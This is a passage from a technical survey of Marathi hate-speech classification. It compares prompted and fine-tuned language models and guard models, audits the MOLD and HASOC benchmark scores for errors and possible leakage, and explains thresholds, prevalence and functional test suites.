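If the test shows a large loss, the team can treat the dialect as another language to transfer to. It would fine-tune the existing Marathi classifier on a few hundred dialect posts mixed with some standard Marathi posts, and check that accuracy on standard Marathi doesn't fall. The new training posts must not include any test posts or rewritten versions of them.

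## Using large language models and guard models

Large language models can classify posts without labelled examples, which are slow to produce for every language and dialect. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama follow written instructions, so a moderator can describe hate speech in a few sentences and ask for a label. Published results for Marathi range from barely better than chance to better than MahaBERT. The weakest results come from small models or from tests without a proper instruction, and all the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

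### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction, a definition of each class and the post. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of Urdu typed in Latin letters, has the model output 1 if a comment is toxic and 0 if it isn't, with no explanation. If a comment contains both kinds of content, the model must "choose the dominant tone". Under this rule, a long, polite comment with one caste slur could count as harmless, so prompts need to be written as carefully as guidelines for human annotators.

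Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled posts to the instruction. These examples can convey a rule that the model would not otherwise apply, such as MahaHate's rule that any swear word makes a tweet profane. The model's weights stay the same, so the program has to send the examples again with every post.

Fine-tuning does change the weights. Adjusting billions of them takes a lot of memory, so most teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it:

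W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the number in W. The constant α controls how strongly the new matrices affect the output.

A ready-made guard model is a language model that its developers have fine-tuned to flag unsafe text. A team can use it without any training data, but has to work with the developers' definition of unsafe text.

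### Prompting on MahaHate, 2024 and 2026

In November 2024, *On Limitations of LLM as Annotator for Low Resource Languages* compared six language models with fine-tuned Marathi models on 490 tweets from MahaHate. These are the accuracies for four of the six:

| Model | Two classes, no examples | Two classes, with examples | Four classes, no examples | Four classes, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
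| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type model | 0.91 | – | 0.73 | – |

Adding examples to the prompt helped the smallest of these models most. With examples, three very different models all reached 0.82 on two classes, but the fine-tuned model still scored 0.09 higher. Each score is based on 490 tweets and has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04, so that lead is probably real. The gap was wider on four classes, where a model has to follow MahaHate's unusual boundaries between hate, offensive and profane. A fine-tuned model learns those boundaries from thousands of tweets, whereas a prompted model depends on how well they are explained in the prompt.

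Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser likewise found that prompted LLMs performed worse than fine-tuned models in tests on eight other non-English languages (*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*).

In March 2026, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Prompting for Zero-Shot Marathi Text Classification*, reported much higher scores on the two-class task. They used the full test set of 3,750 tweets, half of them hateful or offensive, and gave the models no examples. They also tried adding a second version of each tweet to the prompt: a conversion to Latin letters, a transcription in the International Phonetic Alphabet, or simply the same tweet again. These are the accuracies in per cent:

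| Tweet given as | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari only | 92.51 | 89.89 |
| Devanagari and Latin letters | 94.05 | 90.45 |
| Devanagari and phonetic transcription | 94.69 | 90.88 |
| Devanagari twice | 92.61 | 90.99 |
| All of these | 94.08 | 90.17 |

Llama 3.3 beat MahaBERT's published 90.9% with no labelled Marathi tweets in its prompt, and Qwen2.5 came within about a point of that figure. With the phonetic transcription, Llama classified about 82 more tweets correctly, perhaps because the transcription makes borrowed English words easier to recognise. Repeating the tweet added only four correct classifications.

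A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 15 points more than one with 405 billion did in 2024, which is hard to explain. General progress in Marathi is an unlikely reason, because the newer model did worse on sentiment classification, scoring 70% to 73% against the older one's 77%. The difference in prompts could matter a great deal. The few-shot prompt from 2024 begins its definition of the hateful class with abuse of a group, whereas MahaHate's two-class labels also cover personal insults and swearing. A model that correctly applied a narrow definition would therefore score lower. The newer models' training data may also have included MahaHate's labels, because the dataset had been public since 2022, and Tran and colleagues did not test for this.

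The two-class task is also easier than moderation because MahaHate's harmless tweets come from public figures. Nobody seems to have repeated the four-class test on newer models.

Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. Researchers have tested later models on hate speech in other languages. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Urdu, and Tonneau and colleagues included GPT-5.1 in their study, which has no Marathi sample. No leading model of late 2026 appears to have a published score for Marathi hate speech. GPT-4o's 0.82 is one model's result from 2024, so it doesn't show what prompting can achieve now.

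### UnityAI-Guard

UnityAI-Guard is the largest project to include Marathi. Beniwal and colleagues gathered 888,127 training texts and 35,000 test texts in seven languages, with 5,000 test texts for each. They fine-tuned three models separately for each language: multilingual BERT, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, and Aya Expanse with eight billion. The table gives F1 in per cent, along with the annotators' kappa on the test texts:

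| Language | Training texts | Multilingual BERT | Llama 3.2 1B | Aya Expanse 8B | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72,164 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 157,591 | 87.9 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 0.98 |
| Marathi | 38,171 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.96 |
| Urdu | 65,380 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 0.93 |
| Punjabi | 34,345 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 0.78 |
| Gujarati | 320,476 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 0.97 |
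| Tamil | 200,000 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 0.83 |

A larger model didn't always help. In Marathi, the two language models differed in accuracy by one text out of 5,000, even though one has seven billion more weights. Both were four points more accurate than multilingual BERT, but the comparison left out MahaBERT and MuRIL, which would have been stronger baselines.

Beniwal and colleagues tested models on Marathi without fine-tuning. They gave the models only the sentence, with no instruction to look for toxicity, and treated the output as the label. Aya Expanse scored an F1 of 65% and was 62% accurate, while the smaller Llama scored an F1 of 40%. Flagging every text as toxic would have given an F1 of 67%. Aya Expanse might have done much better with a proper instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how well prompting works.

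The labels are a bigger problem. Beniwal and colleagues scraped text from the web and labelled it toxic if it contained a word from a hand-made list, and non-toxic otherwise. A model can learn these labels just by learning the list.

Two student volunteers per language, all native speakers, judged the test texts by the harm categories of Llama Guard 3. Here too, the project counted texts with certain toxic terms as toxic. Two annotators who follow a word list will agree almost perfectly, so the Marathi kappa of 0.96 partly measures how easy the rule is to apply.

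The Gujarati results show how misleading such scores can be. Multilingual BERT flagged none of the 2,490 harmless texts and missed only about 12 of the 2,510 toxic ones. No realistic moderation task is that easy. One of the two Gujarati sources is a collection of Wikipedia articles, which presumably supplied harmless texts. A classifier could separate encyclopaedia prose from abuse by style alone, or by the listed words, without ever having to judge a heated but acceptable comment. Without Gujarati, Aya Expanse's average F1 falls from 87.0% to 84.9%.

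The Tamil and Punjabi texts also come largely from outside social media. The Punjabi sources are news outlets, and the Tamil ones include a newspaper and a children's story website.

Marathi has better sources, MahaHate and MOLD, whose tweets already had human labels, though it isn't clear whether the word list overrode any of those labels. UnityAI-Guard has 43,171 Marathi texts, but two-class MahaHate and the original MOLD together contain only about 40,000 tweets. The extra texts could be duplicates or come from another source. MahaHate and MOLD are not suitable for testing UnityAI-Guard independently, because its training data probably include most of both.

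### Fine-tuned language models against BERT-type models

Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, asked whether large language models can replace BERT-type models. They built IndoHateMix, a set of 11,725 posts from the Indian microblogging site Koo that mix Hindi and English. They found accounts by searching for words such as "Khalistan", "Pakistan" and "Election", then followed links to those accounts' followers. Three annotators labelled 38% of the posts as hate, with a kappa of 0.69.

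One study fine-tuned four language models with LoRA and tested GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning, using the same short prompt for all five models. The models had to answer "Hate" or "Non-Hate", but the prompt did not define either label.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.72 |
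| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Perspective API | 0.70 | 0.59 |

XLM-R's F1 of 0.33 is almost certainly a mistake, since the paper gives both its precision and its recall as 0.74. Llama scores 0.10 higher than multilingual BERT in accuracy but only 0.05 higher in F1.

The most useful result for low-resource languages is that Llama fine-tuned on a random tenth of the training posts, roughly 820, did better than multilingual BERT fine-tuned on all of them. Singh and colleagues averaged the small-data results over five runs, so a lucky sample is unlikely to explain this.

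They conclude that researchers may do better to collect varied data than to build specialised models. The experiment supports this only in part, because it left out the most relevant specialised models, such as MuRIL and HingBERT, which would have been a fairer test than general multilingual BERT. The labels are also very broad. One post labelled as hate only complains that party leaders embrace a man whom the writer considers a "stupid friend". A model that predicts such labels well is good at finding political hostility, but may not be good at finding attacks on a religion or caste.

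DweshVaani, which Varad Srivastava presented in 2025, is a language model for detecting religious hate speech in mixed Hindi and English. Restricting the task to religion should make it easier to define what counts as hate speech, but such a model can't replace a general classifier, which also has to recognise abuse based on caste, gender or region.

A 2025 competition on languages written in Devanagari allows a comparison with a stronger BERT-type model. Marathi was only in the language identification task, and the hate speech tasks used tweets in Hindi and Nepali. Of the 19,019 training tweets, 2,214 (12%) were hateful, which is closer to real conditions than MahaHate's even split. *1-800-SHARED-TASKS @ NLU of Devanagari Script Languages* (Purbey, Pullakhandam et al., 2024) fine-tuned both large language models and BERT-type models. Gemma 2 9B and IndicBERT v2 effectively tied on the test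 tweets, with F1 scores of 0.7588 and 0.7582. A majority vote of these two and a larger Gemma scored 0.7652.

To help the BERT-type models with the rare hateful class, the team used focal loss, which changes how much each tweet counts in training:

loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and the team set γ to 4. For a tweet that the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence, (1 − p)⁴ is 0.0001, compared with 0.0625 at 50% confidence. Training therefore concentrates on difficult tweets instead of the thousands of obviously harmless ones.

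Gemma 2 9B, a large language model, was clearly better than the BERT-type models at identifying whether a hateful tweet attacked an individual, an organisation or a community. On held-out development tweets, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for XLM-R and 0.46 for IndicBERT v2. Only 2,214 hateful tweets were available for training, and 284 of them attacked communities. On the final test, Gemma 2 9B scored at most 0.65, and a version with 27 billion weights scored 0.68. Purbey and colleagues made only limited attempts with BERT-type models on this task, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

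Together with the IndoHateMix result, this suggests that large language models help most where labelled examples are scarce. For Marathi, the obvious task to try one on is identifying the target of an insult, because MOLD 2.0 has few examples of attacks on groups. *LLMsAgainstHate@NLU of Devanagari Script Languages 2025* (Sidibomma, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned only a small share of the weights for this competition, so teams that can't retrain a whole model can use the approach.

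### IndicGuard: a guard for chatbots

L3Cube has also released a guard model. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion weights to judge conversations in English and ten Indian languages. Given a conversation and a list of 23 categories of harm, the model labels the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer separately as safe or unsafe, and lists the categories that apply.

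IndicGuard's training data came from an existing safety dataset that was mostly in English, with the part on cultural subjects such as religion and caste in Hindi. The team used Google Translate to produce about 25,000 training items per language and 1,964 for testing. For Marathi prompts, IndicGuard scored an F1 of 0.886, close to its 0.891 for English. It scored highest on jailbreaks (0.928), which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and lowest on culturally specific harms (0.863).

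The small gap between languages is weak evidence of how well the model handles real Marathi posts. The Marathi test items are translations of the same texts, with the same labels, so they contain none of the spelling, slang or mixed language of real users. The model was also trained on output from the same translation program. It scored 0.753 on Konkani, which was not in the training data. That is encouraging for a language with no listed hate speech dataset, but the score measures recognition of unsafe prompts rather than hate speech specifically.

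Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard never flagged a safe prompt in XSTest, a prompt set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Their percentages don't support this. The percentages match a test of 450 prompts in which the scoring program treated only one as safe. The model flagged 263 of the 450. XSTest contains only 200 unsafe prompts, so if the team used the standard set, IndicGuard wrongly flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe ones. A team that plans to use IndicGuard should measure its false alarms again.

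Even an accurate guard model for chatbots is not automatically a classifier of public posts, because it answers a different question. It judges whether a chatbot should help with a request, while a hate speech classifier judges whether a statement attacks people for belonging to a group. These invented texts show how the correct labels can differ:

| Text, in translation | Guard model for chatbots | Hate speech classifier |
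|---|---|---|
| "Where can I buy illegal drugs in Pune?" | Unsafe | Acceptable |
| "Which insults do people use against Dalits? I'm training moderators" | Safe, or needs caution | Acceptable |
| "You useless fool, resign!" | Probably safe | Offensive, but not hateful |
| "A family of that caste has moved in. Lock up your silver" | Should be unsafe, but contains no request | Hateful |

Using only the guard's hate category would remove the first kind of error, but it wouldn't help the model recognise insinuation in a short post, because the model was trained on prompts and answers. False alarms also have different consequences in the two tasks. In a chatbot, a false alarm annoys one user, who can rephrase the question, but on a public platform it can suppress a post that others wanted to read.

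UnityAI-Guard is closer to what a moderator needs because its Marathi data are tweets, but its broad "toxic" label doesn't separate hate speech from other harms either.

### Cost, speed and consistency

The hardware used ranges from modest to expensive. Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard on two older graphics cards with 14.5 gigabytes of memory each, by storing each frozen weight in four bits. Singh and colleagues used one 40-gigabyte card. Tran and colleagues ran their 70-billion-weight models on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte cards. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone of such a model take up about 140 gigabytes. A BERT-type model has at most a few hundred million weights and can classify many posts at once on a single small card.

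Renting a model through an API avoids buying hardware, but the bill grows with the length of the prompt. If an instruction takes 150 tokens, a tweet takes 50, and a provider charges $0.50 per million tokens, classifying a million tweets would cost $100. Adding eight example tweets to every prompt would raise this to $300. Speed can be a tighter limit than price. UnityAI-Guard's public interface accepts 60 requests a minute, so a million tweets would take more than 11 days.

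A language model may give the same post different scores on different runs because it normally picks each word with some randomness, whereas a fine-tuned classifier with fixed weights always gives the same score. Tran and colleagues switched this randomness off, and Singh and colleagues kept it very low. The 2024 Marathi study entered its tweets into ChatGPT by hand with the default settings, so its GPT-4o scores would be hard to reproduce exactly. A provider can also update or withdraw a hosted model, which changes the classifier even if the moderators didn't choose to change it.

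Large language models can also return something other than a label. Ingle, Ghode and colleagues (2026) studied the recognition of Marathi names of people and places in *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*. They note that large language models may skip words or change the format. The best one scored an F1 of 0.69, against 0.91 for a fine-tuned MahaBERT. The problem should be smaller for hate speech, because one label per post is much easier to produce than one per word, but the program still needs a rule for answers it cannot read. IndicGuard's evaluation counts them as errors, which is better than silently treating them as "safe".

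A label of 1 or 0 also gives moderators no threshold to adjust. They can ask the model for a score from 0 to 100 instead, but a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the post is hateful. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes such calibration failures and adds that models often rely on ideas of harm learned during safety training, which can fit regional norms badly.

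To measure how much a prompt's wording affects the results, a team can write three versions with the same meaning and run each twice on a few hundred of its own labelled posts. If results differ more between versions than between runs of the same version, which vary only through randomness, the wording matters. The team should choose the final version on these posts and report its score on other labelled posts.

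The team can use the same posts to decide whether a current language model is worth its price. If it clearly beats a fine-tuned MahaBERT, the team can still use MahaBERT for the posts it classifies with confidence and send only the rest to the language model. If 5% of posts are uncertain, the bill falls by 95%. This won't catch hateful posts that MahaBERT confidently labels as not hateful, so the team should also send the language model a small random sample of the posts with that label.

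## Checking whether a test score can be trusted

The highest published scores for offensive Marathi come from HASOC 2022, the competition that turned MOLD 2.0's three levels into three tasks. They are far above what the dataset's authors reported in the same year. These are the macro-F1 scores. For the authors, the table shows the best model trained only on MOLD 2.0:

| Level | Dataset's authors | HASOC 2022 winner | HASOC 2022 runner-up |
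|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive or not | 0.85 | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| B: targeted or untargeted | 0.74 | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| C: individual, group or other | 0.65 | 0.961 | 0.793 |

With transfer from other languages or extra machine-labelled tweets, the authors reached 0.87, 0.76 and 0.74, still well below the winning scores. Better models probably don't explain the gap. The level A winner listed by Ranasinghe and colleagues used a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. A year earlier, *Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification in Hindi and Marathi Language Tweets* (2021) reported 0.752 for a random forest on the HASOC 2021 Marathi data. Bestgen's logistic regression on character n-grams rose from about 0.86 in 2021 to 0.937 in 2022, although he had simplified it. The training set had grown from 1,874 tweets to 3,103, but that would not normally remove nine-tenths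 of a random forest's shortfall from a perfect score.

### Were the tasks the same?

Only level A was the same task at HASOC as in the experiments by Zampieri and colleagues, who created the dataset. They trained their level B models to separate two classes and their level C models to separate three. At HASOC, as Bestgen points out, teams had to label all 510 test tweets at every level without knowing which were offensive, so they needed an extra "irrelevant" class at levels B and C. *Baseline BERT models for Conversational Hate Speech Detection in Code-mixed tweets* (Ghosh, Senapati and Garain, 2022) lists the same three classes for level B and four for level C.

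An extra class can raise macro-F1 if it is easy to recognise. Bestgen didn't know how the organisers calculated the score. The effect would be largest if they counted irrelevant tweets as a class and a system recognised them perfectly. The authors' 0.65 at level C would then become (3 × 0.65 + 1) / 4, or 0.74, and their 0.74 at level B would become 0.83. The extra class could account for at most about half the gap at level B and less than a third at level C.

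Some low scores may reflect a misunderstanding of the task format. At level B, third place scored 0.696, far behind the runner-up's 0.915. A team that trained only on offensive tweets would have had to label every harmless tweet as targeted or untargeted. Even if it classified all 260 offensive tweets correctly, splitting the 250 harmless ones evenly between the two labels would lower its macro-F1 to 0.67.

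Ghosh and colleagues included the extra class, but their MahaBERT model scored 0.90 at level A, 0.31 at level B and 0.21 at level C. A drop this steep could come from poor predictions or from mismatched label codes. Bestgen also reports significant problems with the scoring, and the organisers changed the level A scores more than a week after the competition ended.

### Was the test set the same?

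The MOLD 2.0 paper and the HASOC overview give the same counts for the test set: 250 non-offensive tweets, 102 untargeted offensive tweets, and 158 targeted ones, of which 51 are aimed at individuals, 51 at groups and 56 at other targets. But some of the published scores don't fit those counts.

The easiest scores to check are those of trivial baselines, which give every tweet the same label. Of the 260 offensive test tweets, 158 are targeted. A baseline that labels them all targeted has a precision of 158/260 = 0.61 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for that class is 0.76. Its F1 for the untargeted class is 0, so its macro-F1 should be 0.38, but the paper gives 0.47.

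That figure does fit another dataset. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced OLID, the English dataset whose labels MOLD 2.0 follows. OLID's test set has 213 targeted and 27 untargeted tweets, and the targets are 100 individuals, 78 groups and 35 others. This table compares the published baselines with those calculated from each set of counts:

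| Every tweet labelled | Published for MOLD 2.0 | Calculated, Marathi test set | Calculated, English test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Untargeted | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Group | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Individual | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

All five published figures match the English test set. The support vector machine's weighted precision, recall and F1 at level C (0.58, 0.62 and 0.56) are also identical in the two papers. Most likely, the authors reused the English tables as a template and left some old numbers in place. The matches don't prove that they tested their Marathi models on English tweets.

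The models' own scores have problems too. IndicBERT's published F1 for group targets is 0.85, which is impossible with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.97, because F1 always lies between the two. At level B, its F1 scores for the two classes are 0.93 and 0.68, which average 0.81, but the published average is 0.74.

At level A, the trivial baselines' scores are consistent with the Marathi tweet counts, but the models' weighted scores aren't. IndicBERT's F1 is 0.81 for offensive tweets and 0.91 for the rest. With 260 and 250 tweets in the two classes, its weighted F1 should be 0.86, but the paper reports 0.88. That would require about 70% of the tweets to be non-offensive, and the figures for multilingual BERT and XLM-R imply about 64%. The training set is 66% non-offensive, so the authors may have scored their models on held-back training tweets, but the figures could also be wrong.

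Kalra, Maheshwari and colleagues add to the doubt in *Hate Speech Detection in Marathi and Code-Mixed Languages*. They scored 0.929 on the HASOC test with multilingual BERT, while the dataset's authors reported 0.82. Different settings could explain part of the gap, but 0.11 is a lot for the same pre-trained model. The dataset authors' scores are therefore a poor yardstick for the competition, especially at levels B and C.

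### Long runs of one label

When Bestgen sorted his predictions by tweet number, they came in long runs of the same label. In random order, the 510 tweets would form about 350 runs, averaging less than 1.5 tweets each. His macro-F1 was above 0.91 on every task, so most of the predictions must be right, and he concluded that the true labels were not in random order either.

The order suggests that someone assembled the test set in blocks, perhaps from separate searches. Bestgen's classifier saw only the text of each tweet, so the order alone can't have helped it. But tweets from one search may share a topic, an author or an insult, and if similar tweets are in the training set, the test becomes much easier. Bestgen doesn't know Marathi, so he couldn't examine which features his system relied on. He suggested that the tasks might just be extremely simple.

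The test set's class sizes also seem to have been chosen deliberately. Ranasinghe and colleagues describe an 80/20 split, but the test set holds only 14% of the tweets. A random 14% would include about 19 of the 136 tweets with "other" targets, but the test set has 56. It would also include about 323 non-offensive tweets instead of 250. Choosing class sizes for a test set is fine, but the paper should then explain how the tweets were selected.

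### Did the training data include test tweets?

A test score is misleading if the model has already seen the answers. This is called leakage, and it can happen by accident when a team combines datasets. Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2022), in *A Twitter BERT Approach for Offensive Language Detection in Marathi*, trained four models on the HASOC 2022 data and then added older datasets. These are the macro-F1 scores, in per cent, on the 510 test tweets:

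| Training data | MuRIL | MahaBERT-v2 | MahaTweetBERT | MahaTweetBERT, hateful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC 2022 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| With HASOC 2021 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| With HASOC 2021 and two-class MahaHate | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 97.5 |

Adding the HASOC 2021 data, at most 1,874 tweets, reduced MuRIL's errors from 48 tweets to 18. But adding the 37,500 tweets from MahaHate made MuRIL perform slightly worse. Chavan and colleagues concluded that the models could still benefit from more data.

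Overlap between the training and test data is another possible explanation. HASOC 2021 used the original MOLD, and MOLD 2.0 adds about 1,100 new tweets to it. If the 510 test tweets were a random sample of MOLD 2.0, about half would also be in the HASOC 2021 training data. Chavan and colleagues trained for 25 epochs, long enough for a model to memorise many labels. If the model had memorised every label in that half, 48 errors would fall to about 23, not far from the 18 observed.

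The pattern of errors fits this too. Chavan and colleagues found that the model trained on more data corrected some old mistakes and made no new ones, whereas extra training data usually fixes some predictions and makes others wrong.

None of this proves leakage. The additions to MOLD included about 450 offensive and 660 non-offensive tweets, so the published counts also fit a test set made up entirely of new tweets, in which case the overlap would be zero.

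Some of the gain may also have an innocent explanation. Chavan and colleagues trained on only 70% of the HASOC 2022 training data and held back the rest to choose the best version of each model. Some of the held-back tweets may also be in the older dataset. If so, adding that dataset gave the model more relevant tweets to learn from, but weakened the check used to choose between versions.

The starting score of 90.6 may also have been low. Kalra and colleagues reached 94.5 with MuRIL and do not mention using HASOC 2021 data. The gain from 94.5 to 96.5 is a difference of only about ten tweets. However, their abstract gives 83.1 for Marathi, so the 94.5 also needs confirming.

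Anyone with the files could settle the question. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the original MOLD, including its test file. The check would go like this:

1. Make temporary copies of all the tweets, apply Unicode normalisation, and remove user names, links, spaces and punctuation.
2. Look for exact matches between the 510 test tweets and each training set: HASOC 2022, HASOC 2021 and MahaHate.
3. Find near-copies by listing each tweet's character 5-grams and dividing the number two tweets share by the number that occur in either. Read every pair above about 0.7.
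4. Remove the matches from the training data, retrain each model several times and compare the scores.
5. Score the original models separately on the matched and unmatched test tweets. If the gain from HASOC 2021 appears only on the matched ones, leakage explains it.

The comparison with the HASOC 2022 training data matters most for the competition. Bestgen describes training only on the official tweets, so near-copies within the official data could explain his score of 0.961, but overlap with the 2021 data can't. Until someone runs the check, MahaTweetBERT's score of 98.4 is not good evidence that a classifier can find nearly all offensive Marathi tweets.

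### What a balanced test set hides

A clean test can still give a false picture of how a classifier will perform in use. MahaBERT labelled 90.9% of the tweets in MahaHate's balanced two-class test correctly. Suppose that it catches 90.9% of abusive posts (its recall) and passes 90.9% of acceptable ones (its specificity). How many of its flags are correct then depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are abusive:

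precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For every 10,000 posts, this gives:

| Prevalence | Abusive posts caught | Abusive posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,545 | 455 | 455 | 91% |
| 11.5% | 1,045 | 105 | 805 | 56% |
| 1% | 91 | 9 | 901 | 9% |

The 11.5% is the share of hateful tweets in L3Cube's Marathi-English sample, and the 1% represents a stream with less hate speech. The classifier is 90.9% accurate in every row, but at 1% prevalence, more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. At that prevalence, a site that automatically hid every flagged post would hide 901 acceptable posts along with 91 hateful ones.

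Now suppose that a higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and raises specificity to 99%:

| Prevalence | Abusive posts caught | Abusive posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 11.5% | 805 | 345 | 89 | 90% |
| 1% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

At 1% prevalence, the higher threshold reduces the number of flagged posts moderators must review from 992 to 169, and the number of abusive posts they find from 91 to 70. Many sites would accept that trade-off. On the balanced test set, however, the higher threshold looks worse because accuracy falls from 90.9% to 84.5%. A team should therefore choose its threshold on posts with a realistic share of abuse, or recalculate the results for that share.

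Recalculating assumes that recall and specificity stay the same outside the test set. That is optimistic for MahaHate because its harmless tweets come from public figures, and the true number of false alarms could be much higher.

Once the classifier is running, moderators can easily measure precision by checking 200 randomly chosen flags. Recall is much harder to measure. At 1% prevalence and the lower threshold, only nine of the 9,008 posts that pass are abusive, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about one. It is more efficient to sample more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold than from the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

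### Testing on another dataset

Testing a classifier on a dataset that a different team collected can reveal patterns it learned that are specific to its own training data. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which the score fell by more than 30%. They also argue that one dataset per language isn't enough, partly because a dataset's biases are hard to detect using that dataset alone.

Marathi has the data for such a test. A team could train one model on two-class MahaHate and another on MOLD, then score both models on both test sets. Chavan and colleagues had these datasets but only combined them, so their scores don't show how well a model trained on MahaHate alone does on MOLD.

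The closest thing to a published result is the 77% accuracy of Gokhale and colleagues' MahaHate classifier on random tweets.

A classifier can score lower on a second dataset for several reasons. If that dataset's annotators used a wider definition of abuse, the classifier will seem to miss posts it was never meant to flag. The relabelling check recommended before merging datasets also shows how much of the drop comes from differing definitions. Researchers should report precision and recall separately, because a classifier that flags too many posts needs a different fix from one that misses unfamiliar insults.

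MOLD and MahaHate both consist of tweets, and both relied on searches for abusive words. A good result on both would therefore be weak evidence that a model can handle YouTube comments, Roman-script posts or insults without swear words. The team should add at least one set of posts from another platform.

### Functional tests

A functional test checks one ability at a time with short sentences written for the purpose. The original HateCheck, for English, has 29 kinds of test. Many come in contrasting pairs, so a classifier can't pass by reacting to a single word. *HateCheckHIn* adapts 28 of these for Hindi. A classifier tested on it should flag "I hate Hindus", for example, but not "I hate apples".

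*HateCheckHIn* also adds six kinds of test with Roman script or a mixture of Hindi and English. Its authors ran 5,884 sentences through two classifiers based on multilingual BERT and through Perspective API. These are the shares that each labelled correctly:

| Sentences | Number | First BERT classifier | Second BERT classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, ordinary Hindi | 3,338 | 69% | 53% | 70% |
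| Not hateful, ordinary Hindi | 1,416 | 33% | 62% | 77% |
| Hateful, mixed script or language | 1,130 | 14% | 45% | 30% |
| All | 5,884 | 50% | 54% | 64% |

The first classifier flagged 69% of the hateful Hindi sentences and 67% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. All three classifiers were less accurate overall than a program that flags everything, which would be right 76% of the time. They did especially badly on mixed posts, where even the best caught fewer than half the hateful sentences.

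The mixed tests have a gap of their own: every sentence in them is hateful. A classifier that flagged all Roman-script text would get full marks on the Roman-script sentences. A Marathi version would need harmless counterparts, as in these invented pairs:

| Should be flagged | Should pass | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate [caste]" | "I hate mangoes" | Recognising the target |
| "[Migrants] deserve no respect" | "Nobody should say [migrants] deserve no respect" | Understanding negation |
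| "[Swear word], all [religious group] are thieves" | "[Swear word], I missed the train again" | Separating hate from swearing |
| *[Group] khatarnak aahet* ("are dangerous") | *Saap khatarnak aahet* ("snakes are dangerous") | Reading Roman script |

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 36,582 test cases in ten languages, including Hindi but not Marathi. It tested a multilingual model trained on three widely used datasets, each in a different language. The model was too sensitive to keywords, had biased coverage of target groups, and made inconsistent errors when transferred between languages.

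A test's expected answers must match the policy the classifier is supposed to apply. HateCheck treats abuse of individuals, and posts that quote hate to condemn it, as not hateful. MahaHate's two-class label includes personal insults, and its annotators marked news accounts that quoted hateful comments as hate. A classifier trained on MahaHate could therefore fail these tests by applying its training labels correctly. Such failures would be a reason to relabel the training data rather than try a bigger model.

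*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), which covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, offers a practical way to build a Marathi test suite. Local experts first chose which groups to include, using each country's laws as a guide. Language models then translated 655 English sentence patterns, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three speakers checked each finished sentence, and the team kept it only if all three agreed with the intended label and found no problem with the wording. This check removed about one in six sentences, leaving 13,579 of 16,415.

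The models that Ng and colleagues tested performed worst on slang. A Marathi test suite should therefore include sentences that native speakers write from scratch, because translated patterns will contain few Marathi insults or allusions.

Functional tests can show that a classifier lacks an ability, but not how often that causes errors on real posts. A classifier that is right on 80% of the test sentences may be right on a much larger or smaller share of real posts, because the kinds of cases tested occur there in different proportions. Functional tests are therefore best used alongside a test on real posts.

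### Scores that go out of date

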